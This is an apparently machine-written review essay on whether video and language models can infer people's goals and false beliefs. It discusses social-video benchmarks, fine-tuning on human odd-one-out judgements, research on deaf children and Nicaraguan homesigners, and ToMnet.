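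Of the 30 models with the best overall scores, 28 were language models and none were video models. The best of these language models scored 0.71 on acting together, while a version of CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions, scored 0.32. CLIP scored higher on whether people face each other, with 0.78 against 0.64 for the best of the language models.

None of the eight scales measures what anyone wants. The closest is the scale for acting on an object, but a woman reaching for a cup would get a high rating on it whichever cup she wanted. The language models had no significant lead on that scale.

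The language models also made little use of grammar. When Garcia and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions, the models' scores fell significantly only for the size of the scene and for acting together. On the other ratings, shuffled captions worked about as well as intact ones, although they can't distinguish a mother comforting a child from a child comforting a mother. Removing the nouns or the verbs lowered the scores on most ratings. The models' success therefore depended mainly on which words the caption writers had chosen.

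In brain scans of four people watching the clips, however, video models on average predicted activity better than image models in regions that respond to motion, bodies, objects and social interactions. No language model was the best predictor in any region. In the motion region, one video model reached a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.26 for the best of the leading image models.

This is probably because captions leave out much of the movement. In the brain region for social interactions, even the best models scored below 0.3. A model could predict how the brain responds to moving bodies without representing what the people are trying to do.

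### Which clip is the odd one out?

Rating scales measure only what experimenters thought to ask about. In *Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Garcia and Isik (2025) used the same 250 clips but let people decide for themselves what makes two clips alike. The 245 participants saw three clips at a time and picked the odd one out, focusing on what the people in the clips were doing, which produced 49,484 judgements. Two clips counted as similar if participants who saw them together usually picked the third clip as the odd one out.

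For a model, the similarity of two clips $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors, $S_{ij} = \cos(f(v_i), f(v_j))$. The model's score is the squared rank correlation between its similarities and people's, which Garcia and Isik treat as the share of variance explained. People agree only partly, so a model could be expected to score at most about 0.213.

| Model | Learned from | Variance explained |
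|---|---|---|
| Best caption model | Text | 0.134 |
| Qwen3-VL (given frames and captions) | Text, images and video | 0.128 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 0.127 |
| X3D-M, the best video model | Video with action labels | 0.124 |
| TimeSformer | Video with action labels | 0.102 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | 0.087 |
| VideoMAE | Video | 0.087 |
| DINO | Images | 0.075 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, a smaller model | Video | 0.058 |

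Garcia and Isik describe a "modality gap", because captions predicted these judgements better than any pretrained video model did, even though people had only watched the clips. But the best video model, X3D-M, came very close. The scores come from 50 test clips, and only 368 of the judgements compare three of those clips with one another. The best caption model agreed with people on 70.4% of these and X3D-M on 68.5%, a difference of seven judgements. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, compared the captions with TimeSformer instead, which made the gap in variance explained look three times as wide.

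Language models as a group do no better than video models. The twelve video encoders average 0.09 and the caption models about 0.08. The video encoder X3D-M beat every caption model except the best one.

The winning caption model is a *text embedder*, trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, which is almost exactly what this test measures. A version of RoBERTa, an older language model, scored 0.089 after this kind of training, while four other versions scored 0.026 or less on the same captions. Differences in training objective therefore changed the scores by much more than the 0.011 between the best caption model and the best video model.

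The gap is clearer between the encoders that learned from video alone and the models at the top of the table. X3D-M and TimeSformer learned to name human actions from labels that people supplied, so they aren't pure video models either. If labels count as words, every model that scored above 0.1 had learned from words in some form. Labels don't guarantee a good score, though, since SlowFast had them and scored slightly below V-JEPA 2. These results fit the weak reading of the hypothesis, on which existing video models do worse. They provide much less evidence about the strong reading, because labels and captions contain information that people added and raw video lacks.

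The task may also have little to do with intentions. The most common activities in the clips are crying, laughing, drumming and brushing. If two clips show people drumming and the third shows a crying child, recognising the activity is enough to find the odd one out. Movement may not matter much either. Garcia and colleagues found that image models did almost as well with a single frame as with seven, and CLIP, which processes still frames, beat every video encoder on the odd-one-out task. A video model's main advantage is information about change over time, and these tests require little of it.

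### What a caption already contains

A person who writes "a woman hands her friend a cup" has already interpreted the scene, and may have guessed that the two are friends. Garcia and Isik contrast "friends boxing for fun" with "strangers fighting angrily". A language model only has to distinguish the meanings of "fun" and "angrily", while a video model has to infer the difference from faces and the force of the punches.

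The caption writers were asked to describe the "actions and interactions" of the people, which Garcia and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured the language models on social ratings. They are surprised that the models didn't score higher, since captions of people in conversation often contain words like "talking".

In an earlier experiment, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022), in *Words are all you need?*, had people rate how similar the activities were in pairs of clips from Kinetics. Other people described each clip with short tags. Without a language model, the overlap between two clips' tags predicted the similarity ratings with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.64 for the activity labels that come with Kinetics. The best method based on tags, which added a language model, reached 0.74, so most of the useful information was already in the words people had chosen.

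Still, Marjieh and colleagues got their best predictions by combining text with the activations of vision models, for video as well as for images and sound. So the vision models contained information, missing from the descriptions, about how people compare clips.

People no longer have to write the descriptions. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, had five vision-language models caption 906 photographs, fed the captions to models trained only on text, and compared the results with how people had arranged some of the photographs by similarity. Machine captions generally matched people's arrangements better than crowdworkers' captions did, and the best of them did better than any of the vision models tested.

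The captions worked without anyone having to interpret these photographs, but they still depended on people, because the captioning models had learned to describe pictures from human-written text. The experiment also used still photographs, so it is unclear how well a machine caption would capture a three-second interaction.

Language models with visual input can do badly when nobody describes the scene to them. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) tested models on films in which moving dots mark the joints of otherwise invisible people. The models had to choose among three descriptions of a social interaction. They scored between 29% and 50%, compared with 33% for guessing and an average of about 96.5% for two people. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer systems have since overtaken. Ordinary video is easier because it shows faces,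 objects and settings. On the filmed scenes of *SocialReasonBench*, models generally recognised intentions more reliably than they answered causal or counterfactual questions.

**Vision models lack some geometric information about social scenes.** *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (Qin and Isik, 2025) described each of the same 250 clips with twelve numbers, which give the position and direction of two people's heads in three dimensions. Adding these numbers to the activations of 351 vision models improved predictions of whether people were facing each other for 349 of the models, with an average gain in correlation of 0.29. Predictions of whether people were communicating improved for 322, with an average gain of 0.15.

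Captions rarely give the angle of anyone's head, so if twelve such numbers improve nearly every vision model, part of the models' trouble with social scenes does not come from missing language. Models whose activations contained more of this information also tended to match people's social ratings better. Two-dimensional positions were much less useful, so the models may be failing to recover depth. Qin and Isik expect that judging motivations and intentions will take more than head positions, which seems right, since two people facing each other across a table could be friends or rivals.

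### Fine-tuning on human judgements

If video encoders lack social information altogether, a little extra training shouldn't help them much. Garcia and Isik therefore trained several vision models on people's odd-one-out choices. Suppose people left clips $i$ and $j$ together and picked $k$ as the odd one out. The first part of the loss is

$$\max\{0,\; d(i,j) - d(i,k) + 0.2\},$$

where the distance $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity. If $i$ is at distance 0.5 from $j$ and 0.6 from $k$, the loss is 0.1. Training then moves $i$ and $j$ closer together, or $i$ and $k$ further apart, until the two distances differ by at least 0.2.

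The second part of the method uses more clips at once. Six times in each pass through the data, it takes 24 clips and rewards a high correlation between the model's distances between them and people's. The training used 24,096 judgements about 200 clips, and the other 50 clips were kept for testing. It changed less than 2% of each network's parameters.

After fine-tuning, V-JEPA 2 improved from 0.087 to 0.172, V-JEPA 2.1 from 0.058 to 0.165 and TimeSformer from 0.102 to 0.162. All three then beat the best caption model, and V-JEPA 2 reached about four-fifths of the ceiling. However, only vision models were fine-tuned, and a caption model with the same extra training might also have improved.

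**Learning what captions contain probably doesn't explain the whole gain.** Garcia and Isik tested this by training another copy of V-JEPA 2.1 to reproduce the similarities that the best caption model found between the clips. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's output. The new copy reached 0.123, compared with 0.165 for the copy trained on human judgements. It also did not match that copy's improvement in predicting the social and emotional ratings, except for whether people were communicating.

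The control shows that the encoder learned something from human judgements that it didn't learn from caption similarity. But the comparison favours human judgements, because the test is also based on them. The caption model itself scored only 0.134, so an encoder that copied it perfectly would have scored the same.

In the control, learning caption similarities more than doubled V-JEPA 2.1's score and brought it close to the caption model, even though it received no captions at test time and was tested on clips it had not been trained on. So the encoder can extract from pixels much of what makes captions useful here, once it is trained to pick out the differences that matter.

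A separate analysis divided the explained variance between V-JEPA 2.1 and the caption model. After fine-tuning, the variance shared by the two models rose from 0.03 to 0.11, and the variance explained only by the video model rose from 0.02 to 0.04. Garcia and Isik argue that imitating language would have raised only the shared part. The 0.02 increase is small but consistent with the distillation result.

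### Revealing or adding social information

Garcia and Isik conclude that pretrained video models already contain social information, and that fine-tuning makes it usable. This could happen because cosine similarity gives weight to everything in the activations. In an invented example, 990 of an encoder's 1,000 numbers describe the setting and ten describe how people relate to each other. Two arguments, one in a kitchen and one in a park, would then get a low similarity score even if the ten numbers matched perfectly. Fine-tuning could increase the weight of the ten and reduce that of the rest without the encoder learning anything new about arguments.

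Information about which cup the woman wants was likewise a tiny fraction of the information in the clip. If an encoder has kept such information, several thousand human judgements may be enough to extract it.

The small size of the change is weaker evidence than it seems, because 2% of the parameters can be nearly two million numbers, which is plenty for learning something new from 200 clips. Better evidence is that VideoMAE started level with V-JEPA 2 but reached only 0.124 after the same training, compared with 0.172 for V-JEPA 2. If that training had supplied all the social information, the two should have ended up closer. V-JEPA 2 had apparently learned more useful information in its original training, although the models also differ in size and design.

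The strongest evidence comes from a test on very different videos, the PHASE animations, in which two simple shapes move around a space with walls and objects. The shapes' relationship is friendly, neutral or adversarial. Garcia and Isik trained a linear probe on 400 animations to identify the relationship and tested it on 100 others. With V-JEPA 2.1's original activations, the probe was right 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After the encoder was fine-tuned on the clips of real people, a new probe was right 81% of the time.

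The fine-tuning included no animations, so the improvement can't come from recognising drumming or a crying child. The fine-tuned model nearly matches a model with built-in physics and inverse planning, which scored 83%. A graph network that received the exact positions of the shapes scored 76%. Garcia and Isik call the test "zero-shot", which slightly overstates it given the 400 labelled examples.

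The encoder may have learned to register both participants. Before fine-tuning, its attention usually concentrated on one place, such as one person's torso. Afterwards it spread to both people, including their faces and hands. An encoder that follows only one triangle can't distinguish a chase from a stroll, so this change alone could explain much of the gain on PHASE. Fine-tuning would then have changed what the encoder attends to, and only indirectly what it represents about relationships.

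The relationship between two shapes also differs from the goal of either one. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, people watching 100 PHASE animations identified the relationship 89% of the time and the goals 78% of the time. Garcia and Isik's probe was trained only on relationships. A matching probe trained on goals would test much more directly whether video teaches a model what agents want.

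Two further controls would help show whether fine-tuning reveals social information the encoder already had or adds it. One is to fine-tune an encoder on judgements about something non-social, such as the setting, and test whether it still improves on PHASE. The other is to give the full social training to an untrained network. If that network also reached 81%, the ability would have come from the human judgements, but if it stayed near chance, much of the ability would be due to the original video training.

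### Social behaviour in generated video

Researchers can test whether the people in AI-generated videos behave sensibly towards one another. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 30 classic psychology experiments into prompts for short videos. In one, a boy watches a woman repeatedly reach for a pen under a table without getting to it. A generator passes if it shows the boy helping her.

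Language models wrote the prompts and checked that they described only visible behaviour and did not give away the expected ending. They also made easier and harder versions by adding or removing cues such as a glance. Human judges rated about 87% of the finished prompts valid. Only 15 of the 30 experiments fit into clips of five to ten seconds, and the scores cover only those 15.

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each video on five yes-or-no questions: whether it shows the behaviour being studied, follows the prompt, makes social sense, includes the right cues (such as gaze), and looks plausible. The abstract gives the number of generators as seven, but the results cover eight. The table shows percentage scores for six of the fifteen tasks and the average across all fifteen.

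| Generator | Choosing a tool | Following a gaze | Understanding pointing | Helping with a failed reach | Comforting someone | Helping based on what someone has seen | All 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 85.0 | 62.2 | 87.5 | 62.2 | 100.0 | 84.4 | 79.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | 85.0 | 68.9 | 82.5 | 48.9 | 100.0 | 53.3 | 72.4 |
| Hailuo 02 | 55.0 | 44.4 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 42.2 | 56.4 |
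| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 45.0 | 33.3 | 67.5 | 55.6 | 76.0 | 42.2 | 52.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | 57.8 | 28.9 | 71.1 | 35.6 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 48.3 |
| LongCat-Video | 28.6 | 44.4 | 57.1 | 33.3 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 39.2 |
| HunyuanVideo | 17.5 | 35.6 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 30.8 |
| LTX 1.0 | 30.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 24.4 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 27.6 |

*SVBench* concludes in its conference abstract that modern generators "systematically fail" at recognising intentions, reasoning about beliefs, joint attention and prosocial inference. That is too strong for the best two systems, which both scored over 80% on choosing a tool and on pointing, and got full marks for comforting someone. They had trouble with gaze and with a task in which a boy should help a woman who fails to reach her pen. The pen task is the closest of these to goal attribution, since the boy can help only if the video treats her failed reach as an attempt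 to get something.

Low scores overstate how much of the right behaviour a video generator produces. In one example, the prompt called for a man to follow a woman's gaze to a drawer, but the video showed the two of them chatting. It still got one mark out of five for looking plausible. A generator could score 20% by earning only that mark on every video, and LTX 1.0 averaged 27.6%.

Gemini's marks are probably too lenient on the questions that matter most. Peng and colleagues had people mark 160 of the videos on the same five questions. Their marks broadly agreed with Gemini's on which generators were better, but were stricter on whether the experiment's central behaviour occurred and whether the interaction made sense, and more lenient on how the video looked. Gemini is also not entirely independent of the systems it graded, since Gemini models helped caption the training data for one of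 them, Veo 3.

Hailuo 02 and Kling 2.5 Turbo did worse on the harder prompts, which gave fewer cues, with Hailuo falling from 62.6% to 49.8%. Unexpectedly, Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 did better on the hard prompts than on the easy ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that strong generators can infer the social situation from very little, and that extra cues are difficult to fit into a short clip. The second explanation may be enough by itself, because a prompt that asks for fewer glances and gestures gives the model fewer to get wrong.

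The main difficulty in determining what video teaches is that every generator received its instructions in words. Peng and colleagues removed phrases such as "decides to help", but "reaches for a pen" still names the woman's goal. A language model could easily continue that story with the boy picking up the pen. The generators also learned from both text and footage, so the idea of helping could have come from either. If the boy doesn't help, the generator may only have failed to draw him helping.

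A better test would be to have a generator continue silent footage of the woman's failed reach without a prompt, especially if it had been trained without captions. SVBench also can't support conclusions about beliefs. Peng and colleagues left out fifteen experiments because they need longer videos, including all five on mental states, one of which was the standard false-belief task.

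## Beliefs: what language adds and what watching can teach

In the false-belief story about the two cupboards, the woman comes back for her blue cup and opens the left door, because she was out of the room when somebody swapped the blue cup with the red one. A written version could add, "She thought her cup was still on the left." That sentence states her belief, and the word "still" suggests that it is out of date. In a silent film, the only signs of her belief are the door she opens and perhaps the look on her face a moment later.

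An opened door is weak evidence about a belief, because people act on their beliefs and desires together. After the swap, the red cup is on the left. A woman who wants the blue cup and missed the swap opens the left door, but so does a woman who wants the red cup and knows where it is. Suppose a viewer starts out 80% sure that she wants the blue cup, and expects people to open the door they believe to be the right one nine times in ten. (The numbers are invented.) If the viewer ignores beliefs and assumes that she acts on the facts, then

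$$P(\text{blue} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31.$$

If the viewer takes into account that she was out of the room,

$$P(\text{blue} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.97.$$

So a viewer who can't track beliefs will sometimes get goals wrong too. But training on video rarely penalizes this mistake, because only mistaken beliefs visibly change what people do, and these are rare in video. The network would also have to retain the fact that the woman was away during the swap until she comes back, and V-JEPA's few seconds of memory are too short for that.

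### Deaf and blind children

People may learn about beliefs mainly from language. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) list several ways this could happen. Children hear verbs such as "know" and "believe", and they talk with people who know different things. They also learn sentences like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", which can be true even if Fred stayed at home.

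Deaf children of hearing parents are a natural test of this idea. Few of their parents become fluent in a sign language, so these children see other people all day but converse with them much less. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews thirty years of research on these children. In the study that began this research, Peterson and Siegal gave 26 deaf children two versions of a task in which Anne moves Sally's object while Sally is out. Most hearing children can pass both versions at around four or five, but only 35% of the deaf children did, at an average age of ten and a half. Two of the deaf children had deaf parents who signed, and those two did well.

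Peterson and Siegal followed this up with a larger study, using three false-belief tasks.

| Group | Children | Average age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, with a deaf signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf, from hearing families, learned to sign later | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Less severe hearing loss, spoken language at home | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
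| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

Deafness itself can't explain the delay, since the children with a signer at home were just as deaf as the late signers and did as well as hearing children. Current language skills don't obviously explain it either, because teachers rated the three deaf groups about equally, although a five-point rating could easily miss a real difference. These comparisons point to conversation in early childhood, but deaf parents may also differ from hearing parents in other ways, such as how they get a deaf child's attention or how much they explain.

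Conversation seems to remain important later in childhood. In a study of older children in Estonia and Sweden, even native signers did worse if their school taught only through speech and lip-reading than if it also used sign language.

*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies in which deaf children were delayed even on tasks with as little language as possible, so late signers' difficulty with beliefs may not come only from misunderstanding the questions. Meristo and Surian also report an eye-tracking experiment without questions, with ten deaf and ten hearing infants aged about 23 months. The deaf infants did as well as the hearing infants when a character knew where an object was, but worse when the character was mistaken. That result needs repeating, because the sample was small and such looking tests have replicated poorly.

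Some of the strongest evidence comes from Nicaragua. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, deaf children at a school in Managua began to create a sign language, which later pupils learned and developed further. In a 2009 study, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave a picture-based false-belief task to adults from the first group of pupils and younger signers from the second. The younger signers did better, although the older ones had spent about ten more years watching other people. The older signers also used fewer signs for mental states. Two years later they had learned more of these signs, and their false-belief scores had risen too.

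This rules out the explanation that people just need more years of watching. It doesn't show that learning the new signs was the cause, because people who learn new signs have usually also been conversing more, and the groups were small.

In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults, aged 26 to 35, who had never learned a conventional language. These *homesigners* communicate with their hearing relatives through gestures of their own. They were sociable and had watched people all their lives. They could tell what another person sees and how an object looks from the other side of a table. They also did as well as the comparison groups on a "false photograph" task, which requires remembering an earlier scene that no longer matches the present one. But they did poorly on false-belief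 tasks, even ones that needed very little language.

The homesigners had on average only about half a year of schooling, which could also explain their results. To check, Gagne and Coppola tested hearing Spanish speakers who had hardly been to school either. This group did better on false-belief tasks than the homesigners, though not everyone in it passed. The result suggests that language matters even without schooling, but a sample of four people is limited evidence.

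The homesigners could deal with an outdated picture in the false-photograph task but not with an outdated belief, so their difficulty was apparently specific to beliefs. They also had more to learn from than any video model has, because they could act, ask by gesture and see how people responded.

Blind children are the reverse case, since they hear plenty of conversation but can't watch anybody. Several studies have found that they also pass false-belief tests later than other children, so hearing about minds may not be enough for normal development. But the delay is hard to interpret, because many of the tests depend on what a character can see, and blind infants miss the pointing and shared gaze that help sighted infants learn words. Sight doesn't seem to be necessary in the long run. In 2009 Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe reported that adults blind from birth use much the same brain regions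 as sighted adults when they think about other people's beliefs, including those that come from seeing.

None of these groups learned from language alone or vision alone, and all had bodies, families and whatever evolution provides. Still, the evidence suggests that language helps people understand beliefs much more than it helps them understand goals, which infants can attribute to others before they speak.

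### What language models learn about beliefs

A language model trained only on text comes closer to having language alone. Trott, Jones and colleagues used this to find out how much of people's ability could come from exposure to language. They wrote 12 stories with 16 versions each. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket either while Sean watches or while he is in the kitchen. The story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the model supplies the last word. Its score is

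$$\log p(\text{first location}) - \log p(\text{second location}),$$

which should be positive if Sean missed the move and negative if he saw it. A model that gives "box" a probability of 0.3 and "basket" 0.1 gets $\log 3 \approx 1.1$.

GPT-3, a leading model in 2022, preferred the right location in 74.5% of the versions, compared with 82.7% for people. Whether Sean had seen the move helped predict people's answers even after the experimenters controlled for GPT-3's scores. Trott and colleagues concluded that language could account for part, but not all, of the human ability.

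The size of the gap depends on which participants are included. The experimenters excluded 513 of the 1,156 participants for failing questions about where the object had been. If everyone who named one of the two locations is included, people score 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. There are good reasons to exclude people who weren't paying attention, but GPT-3 also failed such questions on 14% of the stories.

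Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test with 41 models whose weights are public. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. The average score was 56.4%, and the best was again 74.5%. Models ten times larger scored about eight percentage points higher. These were mostly small models from before 2026, and the main test gave them no chance to reason before answering, so the scores don't show how well the strongest current systems would do. They do show that a model can learn from a huge amount of text and still do worse than people on a very simple story about a book.

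Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found a large part of the reason by looking separately at the stories in which the character is right. They gave the same 192 passages to 17 open models. Larger models did better when the character was mistaken, but worse when the character knew the truth. Using only false-belief stories would have shown steady progress and missed the decline on true-belief stories.

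Much of the pattern came from the word "thinks". When the last sentence contained it, the models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. People tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they doubt that Bo went, and "Alex knows" when they don't. A model trained on such sentences can learn that "thinks" is often followed by something untrue, and then name the wrong location even though Sean watched Anna move the book. Kouwenhoven and colleagues isolated a "think" direction in a model's activations and identified it as a cause of this behaviour by adjusting it. The bias appeared during the original training on text. Tuning models to follow instructions reduced it somewhat, and further training in reasoning strengthened it.

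People have the same bias. In the comparison with 41 models, "thinks" affected people by an amount close to the middle of the range for models, while what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model. Text therefore teaches models a useful clue about beliefs much more easily than it teaches them to work out who saw what. The clue is some of the advantage that language was supposed to have, but it is also a shortcut, which a true-belief story containing "thinks" is enough to reveal.

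Commercial models have been stronger for some time. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which large ones performed about as well as adults on a range of tests. Familiar stories have lost most of their value as a measure, both because of these results and because small changes to the stories made earlier models fail, as with Ullman's transparent bag.

Newer tests involve predicting what a person will do next. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) presents 448 situations, most of them written stories, with six possible actions for each. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had an average F1 score of 63.3% when they answered directly and 74.6% when they reasoned first, while people scored 98.5%. F1 combines two kinds of error and can be read much like accuracy here. Many of the situations involve emotions and social norms as well as beliefs, so the gap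 between models and people can't all be due to beliefs.

Researchers have also looked inside models to find out whether they track beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reported that probes could read from a model's activations what each character in a story believed, and that changing those activations changed the model's answers. Other researchers have since isolated small parts of models that seem to be needed for answering false-belief questions. But *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* suggests that those parts may not be specific to reasoning about minds. The homesigners' results suggest that people handle outdated photographs and outdated beliefs separately, so a language model may reach the right answer by a different process from the one people use.

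### A network that learned about false beliefs without language

A model can learn to predict what a mistaken agent will do without language. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet only on the movements of simple agents in a grid, and it learned to predict how agents with false beliefs would act.

Each agent lives in a small maze with four coloured objects and prefers one of them. To get the full reward, it has to step on a star first and then go to its favourite object. It can only see the five-by-five square around it, but it can remember what it has passed. ToMnet receives four of the agent's earlier games and the beginning of a new one. One part of the network, $f$, summarises each earlier game $\tau_j$, and the sum describes the agent's character:

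$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\tau_j).$$

A second part, $g$, combines this with the agent's moves so far in the current game, $\tau_{\text{now}}$, to describe its present state of mind:

$$e_{\text{mental}} = g(\tau_{\text{now}}, e_{\text{char}}).$$

A third part uses both descriptions and the current layout of the maze to predict the agent's next move and other behaviour. The network is trained without any labels for what the agent wants or believes.

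False beliefs arise because the objects sometimes change places when the agent steps on the star. If this happens outside its view, the agent heads back to where its favourite object used to be. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 such agents and tested it on 40 others. In the test, an agent passed its favourite object on the way to the star, so that the object lay to the left, and then the objects either swapped or stayed. The measure was how much the swap reduced the probability of going left:

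$$\frac{P(\text{left} \mid \text{no swap}) - P(\text{left} \mid \text{swap})}{P(\text{left} \mid \text{no swap})}.$$

If an agent's probability of going left is 0.8 without the swap and 0.2 with it (invented values), the reduction is 75%. The real agents became much less likely to go left when they could see the swap, and didn't change course when they couldn't. ToMnet predicted this pattern, although it saw the whole maze and every swap. Its predictions differed less sharply between visible and hidden swaps than the agents' behaviour did, and in other mazes it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant changes.

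ToMnet made much the same predictions even when its training included no swaps. An agent with a small field of view constantly walks past things it can't see, even if no objects ever move. A network can learn from this that agents respond only to what they have seen, and then apply that to a swap. So false beliefs may not need to be common in the training data if ignorance is common. This weakens the argument from rarity, because films often show people who don't yet know something.

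ToMnet learned more than a fixed rule to ignore changes more than two squares away. That rule would be enough if all agents had identical eyesight, but Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained the network on a mixture of agents with different fields of view, and it predicted from their past behaviour which of them would miss a swap. The task still involved nothing like a closed door, a lie or a message from a friend.

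ToMnet is also far from a video model. It received the maze as a grid of labelled squares and each move as a symbol, so it never had to find an agent in a picture. It was trained only to predict the agent, with no details such as lamplight or wood grain to predict as well, so the bit about the agent in the earlier calculation was nearly the whole loss. The agents were small programs, each with a single favourite object.

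Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train ToMnet on beliefs that agents reported before it could state what an agent believed. They doubt that this would scale, since nobody has such complete access to other people's beliefs. The closest people get is being told what someone believes, which requires language.

ToMnet shows that behaviour can contain enough information to learn about beliefs. It doesn't show whether ordinary footage does, and there appear to be no published results for any pure video encoder on a false-belief task. An encoder that tracks the woman's belief should have a higher prediction error for the left door than for the right if she watched the swap, and the reverse if she missed it.

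### Questions about filmed people

Most tests of beliefs in video use models that have already learned from text. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses footage from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. It has separate questions about the wearer's goal, belief and next actions, whereas many tests combine these abilities.

The models did nearly as well as people on goals. Most scored over 80% when given enough context, compared with close to 90% for people and 33% for guessing. On beliefs and next actions, the best models scored just over 50%, while people scored 70% on beliefs and 77% on next actions, and guessing would give 25%. The human figures come from only four people, and the models included GPT-4 Turbo, which is long out of date. The results fit the hypothesis that goals are easier to infer than beliefs, even for models trained on a lot of text.

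Some of that difference comes from how the questions were made. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the "correct" belief from a description of what the wearer did next, so it is an interpretation of behaviour that nobody checked with the wearer. The wrong answers had to fit the correct goal, which made them hard to rule out. The wearer's belief could also be true, for example that a tool is needed for the next step. So the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can tell what someone has in mind at that moment, and much less whether it can track a false belief.

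Li and colleagues also compared video frames with written narrations of the same clips. Language models that received the narrations had the best scores on beliefs and actions. But when the models got only the last moment before the question, a frame was more useful than a line of text. In one example, the frame showed the wearer reaching for a pair of scissors, which the narration didn't mention. People who had watched the clips wrote the narrations, so here too the text models had human help.

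Other benchmarks deliberately mix text and video. MuMA-ToM, from 2024, shows two people in a home and gives part of the evidence as video and part as text. Its questions cover beliefs, whether one person is trying to help or hinder the other, and what each thinks the other wants. People did far better than the multimodal models of the time, and a method that combined a language model with inverse planning scored between the two. *SocialReasonBench* supplies a written background for every clip. A good score on either benchmark can't show how much a model relied on the video.

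### Failures of perception

A low score on such a test is also hard to interpret, because a model can fail before it has to reason about beliefs. To predict which cupboard the woman opens, it has to recognise both cups, notice that she has left, see the swap, remember which cup is behind which door, and recognise her when she returns. Suppose it reasons perfectly about beliefs but gets each step right only 90% of the time. It gets all five right in $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of films. If it guesses between the two doors in the rest, it scores about 80%, and an experimenter might conclude that it has a patchy understanding of beliefs.

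Developmental psychologists deal with this by asking children where the object is now and where it was at the beginning. Video tests need the same control questions and a text version of the task.

*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of control to study what another person can see, which is simpler than what they believe. In one task, a model views a room from above, with a person in it and a number on the floor. A 6 may look like a 9 from where that person stands. In early trials the models couldn't tell which way the person was facing, so the experimenters added an arrow.

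With the arrow, GPT-4o mini named the symbol the person saw 82% of the time when the person's viewpoint was close to its own, and 7% of the time when the two were nearly opposite. A model that always reports its own view would produce this kind of result. OpenAI's o3 did better from the opposite side, at 72%, but worse at the angles in between. This may be because it had learned to turn symbols upside down whenever somebody faces the other way.

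The other task uses a grid of objects, some of which are hidden from a "director" who stands behind it and asks for things like "the smallest star". The right answer leaves out stars that only the model can see. Prunty and colleagues also drew the grid in text characters, which removes most of the visual difficulty. The models did better on that version but had trouble with the same conditions in both, so perception was only part of the problem. All four models have since been superseded, but the method will remain useful.

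### From belief to action

A system might also have information about what somebody believes and not use it. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put two simulated characters in a room with two boxes, one of which contains money. One character knows which box has the money and has to guide the other towards it or away from it by moving, looking, making facial expressions and occasionally talking. To mislead the other character, it must plan around what the other will conclude, because simply going after the money would reveal where it is.

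The experimenters tested 11 vision-language models with up to 15 billion parameters. In some trials they told the models to consider the other character's beliefs, but this made no reliable difference to what the models did. Most models couldn't move and look consistently towards one box. When one character did give clear signals, the other usually failed to follow them. One model's signals improved when the experimenters removed its view of the room.

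A system with a built-in module for reasoning about other minds succeeded in every condition, so the task is possible. The failures are still weak evidence about beliefs, because a small language model may be bad at steering a character around a room. But they show that a correct answer about a belief doesn't guarantee a sensible action.

One proposed remedy is to include beliefs in the world model. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) suggested that assistants and robots need "mental world models" of their users' goals and beliefs. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, says that neither V-JEPA nor the generative world models include mental states. They weren't designed to, but a network can learn to represent things it wasn't designed to represent, as ToMnet did.

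Fei and Zhao turned the idea into a working method that uses existing language models without further training. The model first writes down the physical situation and what everyone believes, wants and feels. It then works out what the person whose action it is predicting can see and know. For each of the six possible actions, it predicts how the physical situation and people's states of mind would change, then picks the action with the best scores for plausibility, consistency and social appropriateness. In a story where someone moves a woman's mug while she looks away, the method should predict that she will look in the old place.

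The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

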